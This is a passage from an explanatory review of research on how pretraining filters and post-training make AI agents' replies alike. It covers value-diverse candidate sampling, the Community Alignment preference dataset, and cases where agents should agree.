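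None of these studies tested whether narrower pretraining text makes an agent's replies less varied. Li and colleagues tested their dataset on exams and common-sense questions, and the other team measured test scores and code prediction. Borrowed filters could plausibly make agents alike, especially since several projects have reused the DCLM classifier, but so far this is a guess. Jiang and colleagues suggest two other possible causes, shared data suppliers and training on text that other models wrote. They couldn't check either, because companies keep the details secret.

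An experiment could separate the effects of filtering and post-training. Researchers could filter one web crawl in four ways, train a model on an equal amount of text from each version, and post-train all four the same way. They could then train a second group of four models on just one version and post-train each differently. If the second group's answers differed more from one another than the first group's, post-training would be the main source of sameness. Comparing each model with one trained on randomly chosen pages would show how much a filter reduces the variety of a single agent's answers.

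### Giving people more to choose from

An agent can't learn from preference data to give a kind of reply that annotators were never shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the annotators' choices won't show that some of them wanted a reply that affirmed their faith.

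The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people chosen to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had written or edited to express different values. The researchers focused on two contrasts that explain much of the variation in worldwide surveys: traditional, religious values versus secular ones, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus personal freedom ("self-expression").

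People in every country differed widely. Most preferred a mixture, but many leaned clearly in each direction. Twenty-one models then answered the same requests without a list of options. In English, almost all the models favoured secular values and self-expression, and their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. Models leaned the same way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, while some gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

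Developers often create candidates by asking a model the same question several times. A set of four replies made this way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and one with survival values 30% of the time. More randomness didn't reliably help, because it varied the words more than the values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write all four replies at once and make them represent "diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the shares to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, so annotators could choose such replies more often.

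To test the new method, the researchers tuned two Llama models on requests from PRISM, an earlier dataset. GPT-4o acted as the annotator and always chose the reply closest to a particular value. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the tuned models expressed the value more strongly than the originals in only about half of comparisons, as expected by chance. With the new method, the tuned models did so in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

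These results show that better candidates make a value easier to learn. But they don't show that people liked the tuned agents more, because GPT-4o both chose the training replies and judged the results. Each agent also learned to favour one value, and an agent that always gives religious comfort is no more varied than one that never does. A developer would still need to know which user wants which reply, or have the agent offer both.

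The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where annotators disagreed. In 44% of the comparisons, the annotator also explained the choice, which can show whether someone disliked a reply's values or just its length.

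Users can try a similar approach without tuning by changing their request. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images. Among replies whose main idea a language model could identify, the share of metaphors using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for an *unusual* fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% rambutan.

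When people ask agents for one unusual answer, they can all get the same one. Asking for several different answers at once seems more promising because the agent can avoid repeating itself within the list, but people who use different agents will still see the same ideas if every agent produces the same list.

### When agents should agree

Agents should sometimes be alike. Ten agents asked why a radiator is hot at the bottom and cold at the top should all mention trapped air, and they should all refuse to help a user poison a neighbour. An agent that gave a wide range of answers in either case would be worse.

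Some of the variety that post-training removes consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from other losses by measuring variety again among correct replies only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. On a test of following instructions about format, 83% remained, so the model had mostly lost different ways of answering correctly.

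Even on factual questions, it is a problem for agents to give the same answer when that answer is wrong. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they always give the same answer, asking all three is no better than asking one. Karouzos and colleagues saw this effect within single models. Taking the most common of 16 answers to school mathematics problems raised the pretrained model's score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, the most common answer was right less often than a single answer.

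Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, accepts that developers deliberately make agents alike to make them safe, but argues that losing variety is itself a safety problem. Post-training can also narrow behaviour that nobody meant to change and that safety doesn't require changing. If people then rely on agents for stories and explanations, they may find it harder to imagine alternatives. In a small test, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and it usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the story began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse a woman.

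A test of one prompt on one older model can't show that such habits cause wider harm, and Rios-Sialer doesn't establish whether this habit came from pretraining or post-training. The distinction is useful, though, because a developer can require agreement on what is true or dangerous and still measure variety among the remaining replies.

For questions like housing policy, someone has to decide which replies are acceptable before anyone can measure how varied they are. Peter and colleagues warn that restoring everything that post-training removes would also bring back toxic views. They want to keep the valuable views but acknowledge that people will disagree about which those are and who should decide.
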